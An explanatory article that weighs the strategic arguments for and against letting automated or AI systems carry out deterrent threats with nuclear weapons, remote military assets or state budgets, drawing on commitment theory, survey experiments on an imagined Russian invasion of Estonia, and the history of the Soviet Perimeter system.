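# Giving AI systems control of state budgets and military forces to deter war: the arguments and the risks

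## What would it mean to let an AI system decide on a state's money or weapons?

Automated deterrence means having a machine, rather than a political leader, carry out a threat meant to prevent war. The idea goes back to the Cold War, when the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it. Most writing on it concerns nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning can extend to other remote military assets, meaning drones, uncrewed vessels and missiles that act on transmitted orders, and to public money, which a state can commit in advance to arms, mobilisation or sanctions.

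Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) described such an arrangement in a survey for *Delegating Destruction*, which asked members of the British public and of Parliament to imagine a crisis in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, Russian AI systems launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is on.

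The weapons, the red line and the president are the same in both versions. If Putin keeps the decision, he still has to give an order after NATO attacks, knowing that it could lead to his own country's destruction, whereas if the computer decides, he only has to leave the system running. Delegation here means giving a system the authority to make a decision and carry it out, rather than just advise the people who make it.

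### Deterrence, credibility and the commitment problem

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. A state can deter by punishment, threatening to hurt the attacker in return, or by denial, showing that the attack will fail. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) explains that denial requires forces at or near the likely point of invasion that can inflict heavy losses while defending. The invader runs into these forces, so there is little doubt about what will make them fight. Punishment comes later, often somewhere else, and somebody has to choose to inflict it, so the argument for automation is mostly about punishment.

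A state can practice deterrence whether or not it is in the right. In the Estonian scenario, Putin deters NATO from interfering with his invasion. Automated threats could serve aggressors in this way, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on strategy.

Credibility is the probability, in the adversary's eyes, that a threat will be carried out. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, set out a model that shows how much hangs on it. A challenger wants something that a defender holds and values it at *v*. If the defender gives way, the challenger gets *v*. If the defender fights, it wins with probability *p*, and the war costs the challenger *c*, so the challenger can expect (1 − *p*)*v* − *c*. Write *μ* for the probability that the challenger assigns to the defender's fighting. Attacking then pays only if

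*v* > *μc* / (1 − *μp*).

With invented figures of *p* = 1/2 and *c* = 8, a challenger that puts the chance of resistance at 10% gains from attacking for any prize worth more than about 0.84. That threshold rises to about 5.3 at 50% and to 16 at 100%, even though the defender's army is equally strong in all three cases.

Suppose the defender values the prize at 10, has the same even chance of winning, and would also lose 8 in a war. Fighting is then worth 5 − 8 = −3 to it, and giving way is worth 0, so it will give way if attacked. A challenger who can work this out will attack. The defender would like to be bound to fight before the attack comes, but afterwards it would rather be free to give way. This is the commitment problem. Nuclear retaliation against a nuclear-armed state is the extreme case, because carrying out the threat may lead to the destruction of the defender's own country.

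In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that nobody doubts a country will defend its own territory, but that it has to make others believe it would fight for someone else's. His remedy was to get into a position "where we just cannot help it", as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. This is called a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises a later choice so that others can rely on what one will do.

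Talk of automatic retaliation long predates today's AI systems. Schelling recounts that in 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and that Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that such displays can have some effect, but he did not want his own government to depend on them. Delegating retaliation to a machine would make it automatic in fact, or would at least create a system that an intelligence agency could look for.

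To deter, a threat must also carry a believable promise that the adversary will not be harmed if it holds back. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, counts this reassurance among the requirements of deterrence, along with clear communication, credibility and knowledge of what the adversary values. She thinks autonomy could make a threat more credible but ruin the reassurance if the adversary doubts that anyone can call the system back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related commitment problem, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not trample them if powerful AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The paper concludes that this looks hard where rivals are already confident that the United States would do so, and more promising where they are unsure.

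### Four levels of delegation

A state can give an AI system more or less control over a decision. Four levels of control cover most cases, and they apply to both money and weapons. The budget examples here are hypothetical.

At the lowest level, the system advises. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) note that the United States has adopted AI-enabled decision-support systems, including in its war against Iran. Even advisory systems can be used on a large scale. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of that war, with AI helping to sort them. For budgets, a model might forecast a rival's rearmament and recommend to the finance ministry how much to spend on ammunition next year.

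One step up, the system prepares the whole action and carries it out once a person approves. For example, software assigns drones to targets and releases them on an officer's order, or a treasury system drafts an emergency transfer to the defence ministry and pays it when the minister signs. The United States has pledged to go no further than this with nuclear weapons. In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) take the pledge to keep a "human in the loop" to mean that people must initiate the action and that the system does nothing without them.

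When an AI system can act unless someone vetoes it, a failure to respond counts as approval. A missile defence battery set up this way would fire at anything it classed as an incoming missile unless its operator stopped it in time. Similarly, a mobilisation fund would start paying reservists two days after foreign troops crossed a set line unless the cabinet blocked it.

At the highest level, the system acts and no human can veto it. The Russian launch system in the Estonian scenario is at this level, at least in the wording that Schwartz and Horowitz gave their first group of respondents, which left the final decision to a computer. A budget example would be a law that commits a fixed share of revenue to arms purchases when an ally is invaded, with payment orders that no official can recall. People still have some choice at this level because, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, they have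 to design such a system and switch it on, and it may still contain an override.

The deterrence argument applies only to the upper two levels. As long as a president has to say yes, an adversary estimating *μ* is still judging the president, and the commitment problem remains. The levels can also blur in practice. Kahn and colleagues describe the fear of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A leader who approves every recommendation has in effect delegated the decision. If an adversary still believes that the leader is deciding, it has no new reason to take the threat seriously, so the state loses human judgement without gaining credibility.

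At every level, mistakes with money are easier to repair than mistakes with weapons. A treasury can freeze a transfer that the recipient has not yet spent, and a parliament can repeal the law behind it, but nobody can undo a warhead strike. But a fiscal commitment is also harder to believe, because the adversary can anticipate a repeal.

### Fixed rules and learned models

"Letting software decide" can mean two different things. The software may follow a fixed trigger rule that someone wrote in advance, such as taking a specified action if certain sensors register an explosion and a particular communications line is dead. Or it may be a learned model, whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data. Nobody can tell from a learned model's code what it will do in a given crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz class the Soviet system as hard-coded. They describe machine learning as more opaque and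 add that there is almost no real data on nuclear war to train it on.

Their argument that automated threats are credible starts from the claim that a computer gives no weight to the cost of carrying out a threat unless someone programs it to. An engineer can check this for a fixed rule by reading it, but a learned model has to be tested, and the results may not support the claim. *The Prompt War* (2025) tested which features of a crisis moved an AI model towards military intervention. The probability of victory and domestic support mattered most. Costs mattered less, and among the four kinds of cost, the model reacted most strongly to international condemnation, a finding the study calls very surprising.

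This was one experiment with hypothetical interventions, and another model might weigh the factors differently. Still, the result complicates the case for using a learned model as a commitment device. A model that gives weight to domestic opinion and foreign condemnation could hold back for much the same reasons as a president would, and an adversary could try to exploit those reasons. The state would then have given up control of the decision without committing itself to act.

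The other concern is clarity. If a government publishes a fixed rule, the adversary knows which line it must not cross and, just as usefully, that it is safe if it doesn't cross it. If a learned model makes the decision, even the government cannot state the line exactly. Lonergan treats this opacity as a basic obstacle to signalling, since even the engineers who build generative models struggle to trace how a given output was produced.

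An adversary can stop one step short of what a published rule prohibits, or attack in a form its drafters did not foresee. A model able to judge unfamiliar situations might respond better in those cases. Deterrence also does not need certainty, and Schelling's theory of nuclear brinkmanship relies on threats that leave something to chance. But uncertainty helps only if the adversary can lower the risk by holding back. If a model might also fire at an opponent who has done nothing, that opponent has less reason to hold back. A fixed rule therefore seems better for making threats, despite its rigidity.

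The same choice arises over public money. A state could have an AI system follow a rule that both sides can read, such as "Buy a set quantity of shells in any quarter in which the neighbour keeps more than a stated number of troops at the border." If the state instead gave a model control of the treasury's accounts and told it to keep the country safe, the neighbour would have to guess what the spending meant.

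### Three families of proposal

Automated retaliation by one state is the oldest kind of proposal and the only one with a working precedent, the Soviet system usually called Dead Hand or Perimeter. The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz, however, find that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use. Erskine and Miller see little inclination towards it anywhere, although they accept that in principle it could strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more likely.

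AI Frontiers predicts that no government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because leaders do not give away the most important decision they could face. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is good evidence about what the Chinese military buys openly, but weaker evidence about secret programmes or about Russia, which, unlike the United States, Britain, France and China, has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

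An AI system could control **automatic spending, mobilisation or sanctions**, which are costly steps short of war, to show a state's resolve before an attack. Sawada and colleagues come closest to working this out in detail. In their scheme, a state commits to a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule sets which visible and costly actions the state will take for each level of resolve. Laws could enforce the rule, or algorithms could assess the state's resolve and carry out the matching action, such as using up ammunition and equipment without causing casualties. The state still decides whether to fight. The theory is careful, but they discuss algorithms only briefly, as one possible means of enforcement, and do not suggest putting a budget under AI control.

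Two searches found no developed, published proposal to give an AI system a national budget in order to deter war. The repeat search, in October 2026, covered only one preprint server, so it could have missed a paper in a policy journal or a government archive. Its closest result was the work of Sawada and colleagues. An assessment of the budget side therefore has to draw instead on the theory of costly signals, existing automatic fiscal rules and the record of automated public administration.

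**A shared system that enforces peace between rivals.** Two rival states would both hand some power to a common system, instead of one state binding itself against the other. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, raises the possibility that AI could broker peace treaties, or that technical means of sharing control over powerful AI systems could prevent wars over how to use them. It concedes that this "may be a long shot". The first step it outlines involves two parties and a mediator, and requires an AI system that can draw up a plan one side finds acceptable and the other can understand. That kind of mediator only advises, whereas a system that enforced peace would need authority over both rivals' weapons or funds, and each rival would have to trust the system more than it trusts the other state.

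## Does removing human choice make a threat more believable?

Automatic retaliation, automatic spending and a shared enforcer deter an adversary only if it believes nobody will call them off. This reasoning comes from the nuclear strategists of the 1950s and 1960s, and writers on strategy usually explain it with the game of chicken.

### Chicken and the doomsday machine

In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who swerves alone loses 1, a driver whose opponent swerves gains 1, and a crash costs each of them 10. If one driver pulls out the steering wheel and throws it from the window, the other can only choose between losing 1 and losing 10, and should swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that most ways of making nuclear threats credible don't remove human choice like this. A government can put its missiles on hair-trigger alert, stake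 its reputation on a public threat or give launch authority to junior officers, but someone still has to decide to launch. They think an automated launch system comes closer to removing that decision.

Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it happen and can still steer. If both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash. Schelling set similar conditions for automatic retaliation. He wrote that a country would not be crazy to credibly give up its choice about carrying out a threat if it could be sure that the Soviets understood what would follow and had control over themselves.

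Early proposals of this kind gave the decision to people who would hesitate less than a president. Schelling describes suggestions that German troops should have nuclear weapons, because Soviet leaders knew the Germans would be less reluctant than Americans to use them. Others wanted to let American theatre commanders decide. Some French commentators proposed putting France's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control, because Moscow might doubt that a civilian would order an attack on the Soviet Union that would expose France to destruction.

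Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His doomsday machine is a buried device that can destroy all human life. It is connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If the sensors detect, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer sets off the device. Kahn proposed the machine as a thought experiment and rejected it, largely because nobody could control it.

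Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, sets out the case for and against a modern version. The response depends only on what the adversary does, so no leader has to stay resolute, and the adversary has little reason to prolong a crisis to test a leader's nerve. But once the machine is on, its preprogrammed goals determine whether the crisis escalates. An attacker might also disable its control system before striking, or someone might set it off with false signals. Johnson concludes that the dangers outweigh any likely bargaining advantage, though he admits that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation.

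### Threats that leave something to chance

Kahn's machine makes punishment certain. Schelling also described how to threaten something terrible without making it certain or promising to do it on purpose.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their survey paper, summarizes Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one climber threatens to jump unless he gets his way, the other can reasonably doubt it, because both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge or take one foot off the mountain. Now either of them might die by accident, and the second climber may give in to end the danger. Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to this kind of threat.

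An AI system that its owner can neither predict nor stop would make a threat that depends on chance. Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) describes a hypothetical state that switches on such a machine in a crisis. The enemy has reason to be careful because it cannot tell whether the machine will escalate. The two arguments for automation therefore require different machines. Kahn's argument requires a response so predictable that nobody tests it, while the argument from chance requires only a risk that grows as the crisis goes on.

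The second argument has a psychological weakness. Johnson notes that leaders tend to overrate their own control over events and to see adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are. A leader who does this would underestimate the chance of an accident on the other side, and so feel less pressure to back down than the theory predicts. However, Johnson suggests that backing down may damage a leader's reputation less when the danger comes from outside both governments, because giving way to a risk that nobody controls looks less like losing a test of will.

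### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon formally modeled two kinds of signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A state that sinks costs spends resources it can't recover before any attack, for instance on exercises or extra troops. A state that ties its hands takes a step that harms it only if it backs down when an adversary challenges it.

The defender in the earlier example values fighting at −3 and giving way at 0. If it spends 5 on military exercises, fighting is worth −8 and giving way −5, so it will still give way. The exercises can influence only a challenger who reasons that a state that did not care would never have spent the money. If the defender instead makes a public pledge and would lose 5 by breaking it, giving way is worth −5 and fighting is still worth −3, so it will fight. Any pledge has this effect if the defender would lose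 more than 3 by breaking it, and the defender loses nothing from the pledge if the challenger stays away.

For this reason, as Sawada and colleagues explain, Fearon found that tying hands gives the defender a higher expected payoff than sinking costs. The penalty for backing down usually comes from audience costs, the punishment that voters or other domestic audiences inflict on a leader who drops a threat. Sawada and colleagues report that researchers have found evidence of audience costs, but less evidence that they are typically large enough to bind a state. Automation would avoid this difficulty, because a state with a working machine that nobody can stop could not back down, regardless of how much its voters cared.

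President Kennedy tried something similar with words on 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. He announced that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Schelling points out that this conflicted with Kennedy's own policy of keeping responses in proportion, and that a "full" response would have been irrational if a missile had been launched. Even so, he thought that merely affirming the policy must have made a single nuclear explosion somewhat more likely to lead to general nuclear war. Unlike a machine of Kahn's type, however, Kennedy could still have decided not to retaliate.

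The danger is that some challengers attack anyway. The defender in the example then has to fight a war worth −3 to it, when without the pledge it would have conceded and received 0. Fearon stressed this risk, and the model that Sawada and colleagues built on his work can be used to quantify it. Suppose that one potential challenger in five would attack even when certain of a fight, and that the defender cares enough to fight in half of all disputes. If the defender signals by sinking costs, war happens only when it cares enough to fight and the challenger can't be deterred, which is 10% of disputes. If it ties its hands completely, it fights every such challenger, so war happens in 20% of disputes. The defender may still prefer to tie its hands, because it then gets its way more often by deterring the other four challengers in five, even in disputes it does not care much about.

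### How believable does a threat need to be?

Deterrence depends on whether the adversary thinks punishment is likely enough. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, applies this to trip wires, small forces whose destruction would draw their country into a war. He wrote that trip wires involve "a more complicated range of probabilities", although people assume that they either work or don't.

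The required probability is easy to derive. An attacker gains *G* if nobody punishes it and loses *L* if somebody does. Write *q* for the probability that it gives to punishment. Attacking is then worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, and holding back is worth 0. The attacker should hold back when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose that an attacker gains 10 (*G*) if its target does not retaliate and loses 40 (*L*) if it does. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below 10/50, or 0.2. If it believes that a human leader would retaliate with probability 0.1, the expected value of attacking is 9 − 4 = 5, and it attacks. If it believes that an automated system would retaliate with probability 0.9, the expected value is 1 − 36 = −35, and it does not attack.

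If *L* rises to 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to 10/1,010, or about 0.01. An attacker that puts the probability of human retaliation at 0.1 expects 9 − 100 = −91 from attacking, so it already holds back. Switching on the machine lowers the attacker's expected payoff to about −899 but doesn't change its decision. The state has taken on the risk of a false launch without gaining any deterrence.

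Automation therefore helps only when a human threat is not credible enough to deter the attacker but an automated one is. Even an automated threat fails if the attacker wants the prize too much or the punishment is too mild.

This weakens the case for automating the defence of a nuclear-armed country's own territory, where the punishment is so large that even a small chance of human retaliation should be enough to deter an attack. Human retaliation may also be more believable than the example assumes. Johnson cites research by McDermott and colleagues which argues that the psychology of revenge explains why policymakers readily commit to retaliation that gains them nothing. Anger may give them a reason to carry out a hopeless counterattack even though it wouldn't help them survive.

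Automation looks more useful for threats of limited punishment, or threats made on behalf of someone else, because the adversary has more reason to doubt that a leader would carry them out. It also looks useful when an attacker hopes to kill the leadership before it can give any order. The attacker then doubts whether retaliation is possible at all, and a leader's determination does not remove that doubt.

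### What the Estonia experiments found

Nobody has data on how governments respond to automated nuclear threats in a real crisis. The best available evidence comes from Schwartz and Horowitz's three experiments on the imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. They recruited 800 British citizens in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024 through the survey platform Prolific, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024 through the polling company YouGov.

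All three groups answered the same main questions. They estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. They said whether they would support Britain joining such an attack, which would cross Putin's red line. They also estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line.

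Only the first group read that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cut that sentence for the other two to allow for an override. Members of the public read either the human threat or the automated one. Because there were so few MPs, each read both threats, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
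| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, no significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, no significant difference |

Among the first group, the share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. But between 42% and 47% still supported military action, depending on which threat they had read. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the changes as "meaningful but modest", which seems fair.

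The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They thought an automated Russia about as likely to use nuclear weapons as a Russia under Putin's personal control, yet they were less willing to challenge it. Under the threshold formula, this should happen only if something other than *q* has changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and that some preferred the safer course. They also suggest that an MP who backed down could more easily justify it to the public by pointing to an unprecedented machine. A third possibility is that *L* rose, because one strike may be more likely to lead to several if nobody can negotiate with the system after its first launch. The experiments did not test which of these explanations is correct.

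In the earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the MPs first read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after this warning. An explicit nuclear threat under human control raised their estimate to 38.5%, and automation added only about half a point more. Automation did more than explicitness to reduce the MPs' willingness to fight. Support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower under the automated threat than under the explicit human-controlled one, and 13.3 points lower than under the vague warning.

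Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automating the threat to backfire on Russia by making the British public feel more threatened, more willing to pay for defence and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of the three compared with an explicit human threat. Fear of Russia was already high and support for disarmament already low, so neither could change much. In the earlier version, explicit threats did provoke these reactions when compared with the vague warning, so the backlash seems to come from threatening nuclear use at all.

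The accident figures raise a more serious problem for the theory. The threshold above assumed that an attacker who holds back is safe. If the machine may fire anyway with probability *e*, holding back is worth −*eL* instead of 0, and the condition becomes

*q* > (*G* + *eL*) / (*G* + *L*).

When *L* is much larger than *G*, this means roughly that the gap between *q* and *e* has to exceed the old threshold. In the first public sample, automation raised *q* by 12.3 points and *e* by more than 13, so the gap did not widen. Among MPs, the gap went from 12.2 points to 10.9, a change small enough to be noise. Respondents may have had different time periods in mind for the two questions, so their answers fit the formula only loosely. But on these numbers, an automated threat made the world seem more dangerous to the public without making it seem relatively safer to respect the red line.

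Schwartz and Horowitz see a possible advantage for the threatening state, since a target that fears an accident may back down sooner. That makes sense if backing down gets the system switched off. But the survey asked about accidents that happen even though NATO has not crossed the line. A target that expects such accidents has a reason to end the crisis, and could end it either by backing down or by destroying the system.

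Another reason for caution is that the MPs answered a questionnaire without advisers, allies to consult or their own intelligence reports. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. With 117 respondents, the study could easily have missed a small difference in credibility. All three samples were British and considered a single crisis in which an aggressor made the threat, so the results provide little direct evidence about a defender that automates retaliation for an attack on itself. Respondents also knew from the scenario that the system was on, which a real government would struggle to find out.

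### How would anyone know that the machine is on?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has switched on a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it, so the machine deters nobody. In reality, the more likely problem is that a state announces such a machine and its adversary may not believe it is on. The adversary knows that the state would do best to bluff, since a machine that is feared but switched off provides deterrence without the risk of a false launch.

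Suppose the attacker in the earlier example is unsure whether the machine is on, and let *a* be the probability it gives to the machine's being on. If the machine is on, punishment follows with probability 0.9, and if it is off, a human leader retaliates with probability 0.1. The overall chance of punishment is 0.1 + 0.8*a*. With *G* at 10 and *L* at 40, the attacker holds back once *a* is above 0.125, so a claim that it considers probably false could still deter it. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly say that a reasonable non-zero probability may be enough to make a government consider backing down. But if the prize is worth 60, the chance of punishment needed to deter the attacker rises to 0.6 and *a* has to exceed 0.625, so a machine that the attacker doubts is on is not much use when the attacker badly wants the prize.

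If claims of automation are easy to make, an attacker may not assign even a 0.125 probability to one being true. Suppose that any state in trouble will claim to have automated its weapons, and that the attacker thinks only one in ten has really done it. The chance of punishment is then 0.18, just below the threshold of 0.2, and the attack goes ahead. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step, given the risks and their reluctance to give up personal control. This is good for safety, but it also gives adversaries a reason to disbelieve any leader who claims to have done it.

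To convince an adversary that an automated system would carry out a threat, a state could publish the system's code, but Schwartz and Horowitz think this highly unlikely because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A test would prove that the system can launch a missile, but not that it will be connected to live weapons during a crisis or that nobody has a hidden way to stop it. Leaders could also stake their reputations on public statements or give the adversary private assurances, which would be more believable if their past claims had been honest. The adversary might confirm the threat through intercepted messages or a spy, but the state making the threat cannot count on the other side having good spies.

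Circumstances also affect how plausible the claim is. Schwartz and Horowitz think adversaries would more readily believe a government that is losing a war and gambling on a recovery, or an autocrat known to distrust his own army. They add that recent progress in AI has made the technical part of the claim easy to believe. Some states might prefer to stay vague, keeping adversaries worried without the damage to their reputation that an announcement would cause.

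Bluffing can make war more likely as well as weaken credibility. In the model of Sawada and colleagues, when the penalty for backing down is too small, states that would never fight make the same threats as states that would. Challengers know that some threats are empty, so they test them, and sometimes the threat is real. War is then more frequent than if states had signalled by sinking costs. The model concerns public threats and doesn't include launch systems, but the same reasoning applies to them. The more states falsely claim to have automated retaliation, the more likely it is that someone will challenge a state that actually has it.

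### The same device in an aggressor's hands

The threshold suggests that automation is more useful to an aggressor than to a defender, because an aggressor's threats are harder to believe when humans must carry them out. A nuclear power needs little help to convince others that it would retaliate for an attack on its own cities, but it needs a lot to convince them that it would destroy London to keep Tallinn.

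Schwartz and Horowitz cite Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence and concluded that nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes the threat. Sceptics of nuclear coercion point to the Kargil War of 1999 as an example of this failure. Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result. A machine that made such threats believable would remove the sceptics' main objection.

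An invader could also exploit what Schelling, borrowing from the law of accidents, called the "last clear chance". When only one party can still avoid a collision, that party has to stop. Schelling observed that the advantage often goes to whoever arranges the status quo in his own favour and leaves the last chance to the opponent. In the Estonian scenario, Russia takes the territory first and then turns on the system. NATO would then have to start the fighting that sets it off, even though Russia began the war. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the threat can be called deterrence, because it aims to stop NATO from acting, or compellence (forcing a state to change course), because it aims to make NATO abandon a promise to an ally.

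The experiments tested this use directly. Although Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to defend Estonia, automation weakened MPs' support for doing so. Schwartz and Horowitz expect any drawbacks for Russia, such as larger British defence budgets, to come too late to affect the crisis.

Unlike a desperate defender, an aggressor has to persuade others that it would risk its own survival for a conquest it doesn't need. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a claim to have switched on such a system is less believable when the stakes are low, particularly in an offensive campaign. So the state with the most to gain from automation may have the most trouble convincing others that it has switched the system on, unless its invasion is already going badly.

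Defence in Depth considers what could happen if the target responds by automating its own retaliation. The fear a machine creates is useful only against an opponent who can feel it and give way, and a second machine does not feel fear. The two systems would not necessarily escalate to total destruction, but it is unclear when either would accept defeat. As in a game of chicken where both drivers have thrown out their steering wheels, neither state gains any leverage over the other.

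Schwartz and Horowitz instead want nuclear-armed states to strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, and to threaten penalties such as sanctions against anyone they catch building an automated launch system. They also favour a treaty against such systems, though they concede that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. A government's claim to have such a system is about as hard to check as a claim not to have one.

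## Which automated retaliation systems have been built or proposed?

It is hard to check how automatic the Soviet Union's Perimeter system is, and accounts still differ more than thirty years after outsiders first described it. The best-known proposal for an American equivalent would give a machine more authority than Perimeter appears to have. Some ships and tanks already carry non-nuclear weapons that fire without anyone approving each shot, but these are for defending the ship or tank, not for retaliation.

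### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners feared that an American first strike would kill everyone who could order retaliation. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the system they built to address this originated in the 1970s. He based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed some of the main details.

The launch function stays off until the leadership activates it. In Blair's account, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that normally prevent lower ranks from launching missiles. The station can then operate without further orders.

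The system then monitors sensors for nuclear explosions. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in a 1992 interview that the triggers were light, radioactivity and blast pressure. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reproduces the interview. Other accounts add seismic sensors.

If the sensors point to a nuclear strike, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff, according to a *Wired* description quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. If the link works and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down on the assumption that officials who could order a counterattack are still alive. If the link is down, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker,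 who could be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* is a history of the Soviet arms programmes, described the bunker in a 2009 interview on Daily Kos. Three or four officers sit in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. They may launch once they have confirmed that the leadership switched the system on, that they have lost contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

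They launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on Russian nuclear command, these rockets broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

The Soviet military tested this last step on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair reports that the first was a command rocket. It relayed a launch order to a much larger missile, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

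### How automatic was it?

The 1984 exercise is good evidence that the radio relay worked. It is much weaker evidence about whether a person or a sensor would give the order in a war, because missile tracking cannot show which one started the sequence. On that question, outsiders depend on the memories of a few former Soviet officials, who contradict each other.

Korobushin said that the system would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told researchers on the same project that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but that it "was never realized". According to Hines and colleagues' record, Surikov's superiors approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a trusted general.

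The chapter on Russian command supports Surikov's account. It describes an original plan in which the command rockets would have launched automatically unless someone sent an order to stop within a set time. The planners dropped this because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun. The version they apparently deployed requires a human order. Hoffman likewise says that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation but abandoned them because they thought it too risky.

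Blair's account falls in between. He describes a small team that has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else runs by itself. Such a system is effectively automatic unless the officers can look at the checklist and refuse to proceed. Nobody outside the Russian military knows how much freedom they have to refuse, or what they are trained to do.

A partly automatic system is the more likely of the two. Surikov might have been expected to boast about the trigger he had designed, but he said that his side had turned it down. Later writers agree, but their agreement adds less support than it seems to because their sources overlap. The chapter acknowledges that there is almost no information about Russian command and control. It takes much of its description from a later book by Blair and also cites Valery Yarynich, a former missile officer who was a main source for the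 *Wired* article.

Partial automation also gave Soviet leaders most of what they needed. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that a few officers surviving in a bunker could still retaliate if he died. Without it, he would have had to choose between launching on what might be a false alarm and waiting, possibly losing the ability to respond.

### A secret deterrent

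Perimeter fits poorly with the theory of commitment devices because the Soviet Union kept it secret. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* recounts that when the *Wired* author Nicholas Thompson told former CIA director James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey replied that he hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". Korobushin told interviewers that Soviet force planning was based on launching while an attack was under way, not on deterrence, though he acknowledged that the leadership might have thought differently.

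Lowther and McGiffin, the American strategists who want a similar system, write instead that once the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. That would mean Perimeter influenced American behaviour, but they offer no evidence that it caused the change.

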